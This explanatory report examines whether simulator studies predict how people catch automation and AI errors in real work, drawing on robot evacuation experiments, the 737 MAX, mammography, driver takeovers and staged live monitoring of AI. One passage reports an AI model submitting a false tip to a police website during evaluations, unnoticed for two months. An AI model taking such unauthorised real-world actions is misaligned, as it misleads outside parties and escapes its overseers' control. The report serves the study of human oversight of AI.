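If each expert's responses to different failures have a correlation of 0.5, 12 experts can't provide more information than 24 independent observations, however many failures each one sees. More failures also make the experts tired and suspicious, and raise the failure rate further above that of a real system.

It is often better to give each expert only a few failures and vary them between experts. Twelve doctors who each see two wrong doses could cover 24 different errors instead of the same two. The researchers would learn less about each error, and specialists would have to write and check 24 scenarios. But the researchers would have a much better basis for saying how doctors respond to wrong doses in general.

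## Whether behaviour in simulation matches behaviour outside it

Testing more experts on more failures gives a better estimate of what people do in a simulator, but it doesn't show whether they do the same at work. Researchers would have to observe the same kind of task in both places, which they have rarely done. The most useful comparisons involve a robot guide in a building fire, an airliner's flight controls, mammograms and automated cars. Only the robot resembles an AI teammate, and the researchers in that study also staged the fire that was meant to be real.

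### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator can have relative validity (differences between conditions go in the same direction as in reality) without absolute validity (the values themselves match). Suppose a hospital is choosing between two screens for an AI that recommends doses, and tests both in a mock ward. The invented figures below show the share of wrong doses that doctors catch there, and three possible results on a real ward.

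| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Mock ward | 90% | 80% |
| Real ward, if the simulator has absolute validity | 90% | 80% |
| Real ward, if it has only relative validity | 60% | 50% |
| Real ward, if it has neither | 55% | 65% |

If the simulation had only relative validity, the hospital would still be right to choose screen A. But if it had approved the AI because doctors in the simulation let through only 10% of wrong doses, it would be badly mistaken, since they let through 40% on the real ward.

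"The same way" can also refer to the order of the two screens, the difference between them or their ratio. In the third row, doctors using screen A missed 10% of errors in the mock ward and 40% on the real one, while those using screen B missed 20% and 50%. Screen A was better by ten percentage points in both settings, but it halved the number of missed errors only in the mock ward. On the real ward, it reduced them by a fifth. Researchers who say that a simulator has relative validity should say which of the three they mean.

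A simulator's validity also depends on what is being compared. Experiments in the same mock ward might rank two screens correctly but two training courses wrongly.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it make a mistake. They ran the experiment first online and later with a real robot and artificial smoke.

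#### The virtual versions

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online workers find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first maze, the robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. One group could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. Another was told to act as if in a real emergency, in which they would "survive" only if they found the exit in time.

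*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) used a more realistic scenario. A robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. Participants said whether it had done a good job. A message then announced a fire alarm, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a standard exit sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Among participants who had seen the robot take the direct route, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of those who had seen the detour.

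#### The staged fire

The physical version used the same scenario. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and was controlled by a hidden researcher. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an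 exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

The table shows how many people followed the robot in each version. The maze figures cover only people who had also used the robot in the first maze.

| | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, cash bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Virtual maze, emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
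| Virtual office, emergency | 71% | 24% |
| Staged fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Behaviour in the virtual office was a poor predictor of behaviour in the staged fire. The virtual office had no absolute validity for people who had seen the robot fail. Even if the true rate at which they followed the robot in the staged fire was only 79%, about the lowest rate consistent with 13 out of 13 people following it, that was more than three times the rate in the virtual office. The virtual office also had no relative validity for the effect of the failure, because the 47-percentage-point gap between people who had and had not seen the robot fail disappeared in the staged fire. A small gap could have gone undetected there, because the rate of following cannot exceed 100%.

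The simulation did not correctly predict what people would do after noticing the robot's mistake, but its other predictions held up better. Most people followed a robot that had made no mistake, in both the virtual office and the staged fire. When the robot did make a mistake, people noticed it in both settings. In the virtual office, only 36% of those who saw the robot take a detour said it had done a good job, compared with 98% of those who saw it take the direct route. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner and colleagues, 2018) reports that most participants in the physical version said they had recognised the robot's early mistake.

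The researchers also tested worse failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken. During the fire, it pointed six others to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of the six squeezed in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that only three of all 42 volunteers left by the marked exit.

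#### More than the smoke was different

The two experiments differed in several ways besides the setting, any of which might explain why people rejected a faulty robot on a screen but obeyed one in a corridor.

The virtual participants had to judge the robot's guidance just before the alarm, which probably reminded them of the detour. The message about the fire also told them that they could take "ANY path" out. Nobody told participants in the staged fire that they had a choice, and Wagner and colleagues report that many didn't notice the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. The virtual participants were online workers with an average age of about 32, while most of the volunteers in the staged fire were students. An experiment could separate these explanations fairly cheaply, for example by repeating the virtual version without the question about the robot or the "ANY path" wording.

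The choice of failures may also have affected the results. While piloting the mazes, the researchers dropped four kinds of failure because people didn't recognise them or took too long to do so. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except near the exit. The published maze results therefore apply to failures the researchers selected for being easy to recognise.

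#### Why the staged fire can't settle what happens in a real one

The staged fire was itself a simulation. The volunteers knew they were in a university study, and ethical rules prevented the researchers from putting them in danger. Nobody has comparable figures from a real fire.

Whether people would follow the robot in a real fire depends on why they followed it in the staged one. Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner and colleagues note that people in emergencies tend to become passive and accept instructions. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, add that people in danger may want to share responsibility for a bad outcome, even with a machine. If any of these explanations is right, people might follow the robot at least as readily in a real fire.

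But some participants said that they had not felt in immediate danger, and several explained the smoke as part of the experiment. A person who assumes that the university won't let anyone get hurt sees no risk in following a bad guide. If that explains their behaviour, people might abandon the robot in a real fire, much as they did in the virtual office, but the staged fire can't show which explanation is right.

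Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour carries over from simulation. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, cite Atkinson and Clark's finding that human behaviour carries over to virtual environments. The evacuation results are an exception. Even so, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a return to virtual emergencies, because physical ones are hard to make convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board. In the new procedure, participants first meet a physical robot that demonstrates its competence. This may reduce one of the differences between virtual and physical emergencies, because participants will have met the robot that later guides them.

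### The 737 MAX: a fault without its alarms

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a test of people's responses to a failure can mislead, although the system that failed was conventional automation rather than an AI teammate. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Two 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

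The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's tests. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing made the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, move in a simulator as MCAS would have moved it. Pilots saw the trim wheel beside them turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to an unintended activation whatever its cause, so it didn't simulate any cause.

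In the air, the false sensor reading affected other systems too.

| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator test | The accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose dropping, trim wheel turning, heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

#### What Boeing assumed and what the crews did

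Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the problem, trim the aircraft back at once and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. It classified the hazard as "major", rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", on the basis of these assumptions, which cover much of what a failure study is designed to measure.

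Three crews met the fault in flight, because the first aircraft to crash had shown the same problem on its previous trip.

- **The flight before the first accident.** The captain used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.
- **Lion Air flight 610.** MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed it back each time but didn't fully counter the last few pushes.
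- **Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.** The crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest, the switches were on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB found that the three responses differed and that none matched what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It also listed training, system design and the pilots' previous experience among the factors that can affect how quickly people respond, so the missing alerts may not be the whole explanation. To measure the alerts' effect, researchers would have to randomly assign crews to the fault with and without them.

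#### Injecting the cause instead of the symptom

The case still strongly supports staging a failure by simulating its cause. In the drone experiments, the AI pilot sometimes leaves a target too soon while everything else works normally. If a real AI pilot left early because it had the wrong position, it might also type wrong distances into the chat, and the photographer's screen might show the same wrong figures. The crew would then have to work out which of several odd signs mattered.

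In a real ward, an AI might recommend a dangerous dose because someone entered a laboratory result incorrectly. The patient's chart would then contain the same error and appear to support the dose. In the mock intensive-care ward, the chart was accurate, so doctors could check the AI against it.

A researcher can choose a cause for the AI teammate's failure, list every effect of that cause that a participant could see or hear, and stage all of them. This takes longer than scripting one wrong message, and it requires knowing how the system fails. Often nobody knows why a language model made a particular mistake, but researchers can at least copy everything that accompanied a real one.

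### Radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Mammography allows a better comparison than a staged fire, because researchers can test radiologists on the same images they once read for real patients. Detecting a rare cancer resembles detecting a rare AI error, although no AI teammate is involved.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread in a laboratory mammograms that they had first read in the clinic. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. An administrator who used the laboratory results to decide who needed retraining would probably have picked too many people.

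But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had also had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic and not in the laboratory. They therefore kept the information the same wherever they could. They had ten experts reread 200 examinations that each expert had reported in the previous five years, and measured agreement with the original reports on a scale from 0 to 1.

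| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Original report and rereading in the clinic, with the patient's earlier images | 0.72 |
| Original report and rereading in a laboratory, with earlier images | 0.73 |
| Original report and rereading in a laboratory, without earlier images | 0.69 |
| Two readings in the same laboratory conditions, by five other experts | 0.77 |

Experts' agreement with themselves was only 0.77 (last row), which is about the most one could expect from a perfect simulation. The laboratory came close to that figure, and moving from the clinic to the laboratory made almost no difference. Researchers studying AI failures could set the same benchmark by having some participants repeat a scenario in the simulator before comparing the simulator with the workplace.

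Agreement was slightly lower when the earlier images were left out, but five different experts did those readings, so some of the drop may be due to the change in experts.

Agreement was also better for the group than for individual readers. In six of the 15 individual comparisons, it fell below the level Soh and colleagues considered acceptable. A test set may therefore be good enough to estimate a department's performance but not to judge an individual reader fairly.

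Soh and colleagues warn that experts may detect more cancers in test conditions than in the clinic, although the increase was not statistically significant. Their case selection alone could produce such an increase. For each expert, they aimed to include ten cancers that the expert had caught and ten that the expert had missed, which sets the expert's "clinical" detection rate at 50%. The experts' true rate must have been much higher, because missed cancers were so rare that half of the sets had fewer than ten. On a second reading, their scores would tend to rise towards that true rate even if they were no more alert than before.

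This is the clearest case here of a simulation predicting behaviour in real work well. The laboratory used similar screens, the same software and the same reporting options. A mammogram is also the same image wherever it is read, whereas a fire shown on a screen lacks most features of a real fire.

### Drivers in the simulator and on the road

When a partly automated car can no longer drive itself, it asks the driver to take over. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found in a simulator that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to such requests, and that their response times varied more. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared handovers in a simulator with handovers on the road.

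Carmakers need different information from this kind of comparison for different decisions. To decide whether to discourage drivers from reading email, a carmaker only needs to know that a second task slows takeovers on the road as well as in the simulator. To decide how many seconds of warning to give, it needs the actual takeover times, and the slowest drivers matter more than the average. If the average driver takes over in three seconds but one in 20 needs ten, a five-second warning would leave those slower drivers without enough time. A simulator could match the average on the road and still give the wrong times for the slowest drivers.

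The handovers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator were also non-critical, meaning that no danger was imminent. Researchers could hardly test critical handovers on a public road, because they can't let the automation steer towards a lorry to see whether the driver reacts. Even perfect agreement between simulator and road on planned handovers would not show how well the simulator predicts what drivers do when the car makes a mistake without prompting them to take over.

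### Brunswik and Mook on artificial experiments

Psychologists were arguing about such mismatches long before anyone studied AI teammates. In the 1940s and 1950s, Egon Brunswik complained that experimenters carefully sampled people but not situations. He proposed "representative design", in which researchers draw the situations they study from the environment they want to learn about. In one of his studies, a student stopped at irregular moments in ordinary life to estimate the size of whatever was in view.

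A follower of Brunswik would take real AI errors at random from a hospital's records and reproduce the patients, time of day and workload that went with them, rather than invent six sepsis patients and give some of them extreme doses. Brunswik's main reason was that things that occur together in life jointly help or hinder people, so an experimenter who separates them creates a situation that nobody ever meets. Boeing did this when it simulated the falling nose without the alarms.

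Douglas Mook took the opposite side in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Mook argued that many experiments are meant to test whether a theory's prediction holds, or whether something can happen at all, rather than to estimate what happens outside the laboratory. For those purposes, the laboratory need not resemble the outside world. One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth model of a mother even when a wire model provided the milk. Neither model resembled anything in the wild, but if infants became attached to whatever fed them, these monkeys should have preferred the wire one, so the result counts against that theory.

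The two views support different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Is an artificial experiment enough? |
|---|---|
| People who have seen a robot fail may still follow it | Yes, a single convincing case shows that it can happen |
| Seeing a robot fail always stops people from following it | Yes, if the aim is to refute it |
| Extra alarms make a fault harder to recognise | Yes for showing that they can, but the size of the effect may differ elsewhere |
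| Doctors on this ward catch 83% of the AI's dangerous errors | No, the errors and conditions have to come from the ward |

Mook's defence is sound, but researchers often want to claim more than it covers. They may set out to show what can happen and end by advising hospitals on what will. Boeing's tests had this problem. They could show that a pilot can counter a runaway stabiliser when nothing else is wrong, but the safety assessment required evidence that crews would do so in an aircraft with a faulty sensor, which is a claim of Brunswik's kind.

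However, representative design is impossible if nobody uses the AI yet, and slow if the AI rarely fails. It also makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI's error from the effect of a difficult patient.

Brunswik's standard is the right one for deciding whether to put a system into service, because that decision depends on how often people will catch the system's errors. An artificial experiment is usually better for finding out why people miss them. When the experiment makes the task easier than real work, failure can sometimes be much stronger evidence about real use than success. If doctors with one patient, plenty of time and a warning still miss a dangerous dose, busy doctors will probably miss it too. But this reasoning assumes that real work is harder in every way that matters, and Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory.

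### What seems to cause the mismatch

Five causes seem likely to matter, but this list is partly guesswork because none of these comparisons changed one feature at a time between simulator and reality.

The two experiments used similar mazes, but participants in one were offered a dollar, while those in the other faced a pretend threat to their lives. In the simulated emergency, fewer people chose the robot at the start (70% compared with 85%) and more abandoned it after a failure. Even pretend stakes seem to have changed people's behaviour, although the researchers had also changed the robot's appearance and the sample outcomes they showed beforehand. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, since people in the staged fire became less willing to abandon the robot.

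Studies differ in how much they surprise participants. Volunteers in the staged fire opened a door and found smoke, while those in the virtual office read a paragraph about an alarm. Airline pilots departed from procedure more often when a stall was unannounced. Pilots assessing a hazard in an engineering simulator presumably expect one.

Simulations can leave out signals that accompany a real failure. On the 737 MAX, the extra alarms drew attention to airspeed and altitude when the urgent problem was the stabiliser. In other cases the missing signals might help, such as a colleague remarking that the AI has been behaving oddly all morning, or a patient visibly getting worse, which a mannequin with fixed readings can't do.

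The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed people's mental capacity and narrow their attention. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, a single extra task slowed drivers' responses. Workload is probably the easiest cause of mismatch between simulated and real behaviour to address, because researchers can give a doctor three mock patients instead of one.

People check a machine less as it keeps working, but most simulations are too short for this to happen. The volunteers in the staged fire had spent only a few minutes with their robot, and the doctors in the mock ward saw one safe recommendation before the AI could fail. Ullrich and colleagues tried to imitate longer use by asking 110 people to imagine going on safari for four weeks while a robot fed their cat. Each day they could enjoy the safari or make a dull trip to check on the feeding. The robot worked almost flawlessly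 until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row, and the cat died if nobody checked. During the successful days, participants' trust rose quickly and they checked less often. Their own experience influenced them more than a demonstration of the robot's skill or other people's reports. Because participants only imagined the four weeks, the experiment can't show how far checking would decline over months of real use.

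## Checking simulator findings in live use

To find out how carefully people check an AI after months of use, an organisation has to put it into real work, preferably in steps that each add a little risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of staged testing to organisations that deploy groups of AI agents. It also advises combining simulations with data from real operation, because each has its own weaknesses.

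| Step | What it adds to a simulation | What it still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial: the AI runs beside normal work and staff don't see its output | How often, and on which cases, the AI really fails | How people respond |
| Supervised early use: a few people use the AI while someone checks | Responses when the consequences are real | Behaviour without a supervisor, and responses to rare failures |
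| Planted test items: known errors in live work | The share of those errors that people catch on an ordinary day | Responses to errors that nobody thought of planting |
| Monitoring of overrides and incidents | Slow changes in behaviour, and failures nobody foresaw | Errors that nobody noticed |

### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI makes recommendations from live data, but the software hides them from staff. Experts review them later. A hospital could learn how often a sepsis AI recommends an extreme dose and for which patients. It would also see how the AI handles late laboratory results and missing entries. Old records may not show these gaps because staff have since filled them in.

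A silent trial can't measure how staff respond to an AI, because they don't see its output. If the kidney alerts that Festor and colleagues cite did harm because of how staff reacted to them, a silent trial would have missed the problem. A silent trial also can't show what would have happened if a patient had received the AI's dose instead of the doctor's.

The live trial gives researchers a collection of real AI errors. They can rebuild those cases in a simulator, including any false laboratory result that misled the AI, and show them to doctors who haven't seen them. The trial also shows how often the AI fails, which a simulation with planned failures can't.

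Silent trials suit AI advisers better than AI teammates. Suppose a silent AI drone pilot would have left a target too soon, but the human pilot stays. What happens next follows from the human's decision, so researchers can check the AI's choices one at a time but can't see what its first mistake would have led to.

### Supervised early use

In supervised early use, a small group works with the AI on real cases while a supervisor checks each decision before it takes effect. Unlike in a simulator, a doctor has other patients waiting and could hurt someone by accepting a wrong dose. The supervisor can record which wrong recommendations the doctor stopped and which the doctor accepted. Ordinary records usually leave out the accepted ones.

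The supervisor may also change what the doctor does. Some doctors will check more carefully because a colleague is watching, and others less carefully because they expect the colleague to catch any mistake. Either way, the results may not apply when doctors work unsupervised.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, lists 17 AI-specific and ten general items that researchers should report about early clinical use of AI decision support. The items cover how far users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, significant errors (including users' errors), and how users' performance changed as they gained experience.

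This is useful for comparing studies, but DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark and no minimum number of patients. A small trial of an AI that rarely fails could cover every item on the list even if the AI made no dangerous recommendations during the trial.

### Planting test items in live work

Airports can measure how often screeners miss rare threats without waiting for real ones. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine's software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag during a screener's normal shift. If the screener spots the threat and presses a button, a message explains that the item was fictional. If the screener lets the bag through, a message explains that they missed a fictional threat.

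The software has a record of which images contain a projected threat, so it can count misses as well as detections. Managers can compare detection rates between kinds of weapon or between the start and end of a shift. Screeners also see threats more often because of the projections, which may counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. That is good for security, but the measured rate may overestimate how often screeners who never see projected threats would detect a real one.

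Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that judging one screener requires pooling a lot of data. If a screener detects 16 of 20 projected threats, the 95% range for their true detection rate runs from roughly 60% to over 90%. With 160 of 200, it narrows to about 74% to 86%. They also recommended a large library of representative items, because an item's angle and the clutter in the bag affect how hard the item is to see.

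False alarms are harder to measure because a bag that a screener stops may contain a real prohibited item even if it has no projected threat. Managers also need the false-alarm rate, since a screener who stopped every bag would detect every projected threat.

A company could test people who work with AI in the same way if its software can stop a planted error from taking effect. For example, the company could put a wrong bank account number in an invoice that an AI agent has prepared. If a clerk approves the invoice, the software blocks the payment and reveals the test.

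#### Why this is hard with patients

Planting errors is riskier in prescribing than in baggage screening, where a screener who misses a fictional bomb lets through a harmless bag. A doctor who accepts a planted overdose has approved it for a real patient, and the hospital must stop it before the patient receives it. This could go wrong if the software fails to block the order, or if the doctor tells a nurse the dose before the software reveals the test.

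A planted error could also do harm even after the doctor rejects it. In the mock intensive-care ward, some doctors may have refused a dangerous dose but still moved their own prescription towards it. Revealing the test might not fully undo that influence. The patient, who probably wouldn't have agreed to take part, would have to wait while the doctor dealt with a false recommendation. Doctors who know that their hospital plants bad advice might start rejecting good advice.

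Planting a fictional patient is safer. A radiology department could add an old, anonymised scan with a known diagnosis to the day's queue, attach a wrong AI reading, and remove the radiologist's report before anyone acts on it. Staff could agree to the programme in advance without knowing when a test would come. The test would still take some of the radiologist's time away from real patients, and it wouldn't work at a bedside, where the doctor sees the patient in person.

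### Monitoring overrides and incidents

How often people override the AI is the simplest thing to monitor, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether they are catching its errors. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. One team overrides all 20 wrong ones and ten good ones, while another overrides 30 good ones and accepts every wrong one. Both override 3% of the recommendations. To tell the teams apart, experts have to review a random sample of the recommendations that people accepted.

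#### Logs from an X-ray science facility

Detailed logs have a similar limitation. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied real experiments that used intense X-rays to examine materials at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist directed a lead AI agent and four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported results. The team worked for more than 50 hours over three experiments, and the researchers kept every message.

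The researchers did not inject failures. They used language models to identify, for each correction in the messages, who introduced the error and who first caught it. The table covers errors introduced by the specialist agents.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agents' errors in the logs | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| First caught by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
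| First caught by the lead agent | 12 (50%) | 31 (48%) | 23 (40%) |
| First caught by the agent that made the error | 8 (33%) | 14 (22%) | 17 (30%) |
| First caught by another specialist agent | 1 (4%) | 11 (17%) | 2 (4%) |

An error is identifiable in the logs only if someone corrected it, so the table leaves out errors that everyone missed. The scientist also had no chance to be first to catch an error that an agent had already corrected. The second row therefore doesn't show that the scientist missed 88%, 88% and 74% of the errors.

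Of the 57 errors caught in the third experiment, the agents caught 42 first and the scientist caught the other 15. The logs don show whether any other errors went unnoticed, so the scientist may have caught everything the agents left or, if another 45 errors went unnoticed, only 15 of 60 (25%).

A second check could narrow this range. Suppose two experts independently review the same work. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's errors, so they probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together the experts found 25, so about five remain. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the true total is probably higher.

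The logs are more useful for identifying which errors a person can help catch. In the third experiment, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05 mm grid. Luthra and colleagues found that the scientist often caught errors by inspecting plots, while the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs.

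The scientist's share was higher in the third experiment, perhaps because that experiment emphasized scientific analysis more, but one scientist and three different experiments are not enough to establish the reason. The counts are also approximate. A human annotator checked 21 of the reconstructed corrections and found 18 fully accurate, including who had done what.

#### A false tip that took two months to report

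Some errors go unnoticed for far longer than any simulator session lasts. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) describe a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

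A one-day session can't reproduce such a delay. If people have the same small chance of discovering an error each day, and take 60 days on average, they would discover only about 1.7% of such errors on the first day. A researcher who runs a one-day study should therefore record the rest as "not detected within a day", which leaves open whether people would have found them later or not at all.

Simulations also usually give participants a reason to check the AI's work, such as having to accept or reject a dose it recommends. In real use, an agent that takes hundreds of actions may do something that nobody has the job of checking. To study this, a company could plant harmless unauthorised actions in an agent's records and measure how many days it takes someone to find one. It should time discovery and reporting separately, because slow discovery calls for better monitoring and slow reporting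 for better procedures.

### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. In August 2026, it revised its main guidance on testing how people use them, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, for the first time since 2016. The core expectations for testing didn't change, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) by the consultancy Emergo by UL. Research Collective, another consultancy, also says the revision mainly changed definitions and paperwork.

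In the 2016 text, FDA accepts simulated use as the normal method for validation, the final test of a device's design. The conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use, with dim lighting, several alarms or other distractions where these matter. Participants can't think aloud, because people don't do so in real use. After training, they have to wait from an hour to several days before the test, so that they can forget some of what they learned.

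Manufacturers should test at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If doctors and nurses would do different tasks with a device, that means 15 of each. The number comes partly from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Samples of 15 of them found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to measure how often they occur. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but one that affects one in 100 has only a 14% chance. If all 15 catch an AI's error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

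FDA describes validation testing as mainly qualitative, meant to find the cause of each error so that the manufacturer can fix the design. According to slides from the National Academies, FDA doesn't accept numerical pass marks, such as 90% of new users programming a drug pump within five minutes. Some manufacturers had met targets like this without explaining the risk from the remaining failures. A successful test with 15 doctors therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence that doctors catch nearly all of an AI's errors.

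FDA calls for testing in actual use when a simulation can't reproduce something important. For example, testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room might not show how people would use it at home. Manufacturers should do simulated testing first to make sure the device is safe enough to try. The same reasoning could apply to an AI that people gradually stop checking. However, FDA warns that people in clinical studies generally receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

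A separate FDA guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), covers which test results manufacturers should submit. At a public briefing in July, FDA staff gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, users or instructions, it only has to submit a short justification and summary. Staff explained that the manufacturer should still meet the same standard of testing.

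This is reasonable for most devices, but an AI's accuracy can affect how its users behave even if the screen looks the same. If the improved software misses fewer lesions, doctors may search less carefully for the ones it still misses. A manufacturer that measured doctors' responses with the old algorithm can't assume the results apply to the new one.

The rules for newer systems are still unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the request drew more than 500 responses.

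### Applying a safety margin

Engineers often design a structure to carry more than its expected load, in case their estimates are wrong. A hospital could similarly assume that doctors will miss more errors on the ward than they did in the simulator. The example below shows how low the simulated miss rate would have to be for the hospital to start supervised use. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions.

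| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| How often the AI recommends a dangerous dose | 1 in 500 uses |
| Share of the doctor's misses that the supervisor catches | 80% |
| Most dangerous doses that the hospital would let reach patients | 1 in 10,000 uses |
| Miss rate on the ward, compared with the simulator | Up to twice as high |

The first three assumptions determine the highest acceptable miss rate on the ward. A dangerous dose reaches a patient only if the AI recommends it, the doctor misses it and the supervisor misses it too:

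highest miss rate on the ward = (1/10,000) / (1/500 × 0.2) = 25%

The fourth assumption is that doctors might miss twice as many errors on the ward as in the simulator, so their true miss rate in the simulator can't be above 12.5%.

The hospital also has to allow for chance in the simulator results, so the upper end of the plausible range for the miss rate has to be below 12.5%. If 100 trials were independent, doctors could miss at most six dangerous recommendations for the results to justify supervised use at 95% confidence. An observed miss rate of 10% would be too high. In a study of 38 doctors who each saw one dangerous recommendation, at most one doctor could miss it.

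The result depends heavily on the assumption about the setting.

| Miss rate on the ward, compared with the simulator | Highest true miss rate in the simulator | Misses allowed in 100 independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% | 17 |
| Twice as high | 12.5% | 6 |
| Three times as high | 8.3% | 3 |

Nobody has measured this ratio for AI advice on a real ward, and comparisons from other fields don't settle it. People followed a faulty robot more than three times as often in a staged fire as in a virtual office, while one group of radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory. The ratio of two is a guess, so the hospital should show how its decision would change with other ratios.

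The doctors in the sepsis simulation would not meet this standard. They failed to stop 17% of the unsafe doses, and the upper end of Festor and colleagues' confidence interval is 25%. Doubling that gives a miss rate of 50% on the ward, twice the acceptable rate. The hospital could still start supervised use if its supervisors caught 90% of the doctors' misses instead of 80%, or if the AI recommended a dangerous dose only once in 1,000 uses. A silent trial could check how often the AI recommends dangerous doses before any doctor saw its advice.

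A margin helps only with the kinds of failure that researchers simulated. The sepsis doses were extreme, and doctors might miss subtler errors far more than twice as often. Boeing could have allowed for pilots taking twice as long to respond and still not known how they would cope with alarms that its 737 MAX tests left out.

Once supervised use begins, the hospital can start replacing its assumptions with data. After 10,000 uses, it would expect about 20 dangerous recommendations. If doctors missed nine or more of them, their miss rate would very probably be above 25%, since a rate of exactly 25% would produce that many misses only about 4% of the time. The hospital should set its threshold for pausing use below nine misses, though, because waiting for such strong evidence would expose more patients to the errors that supervisors also miss.
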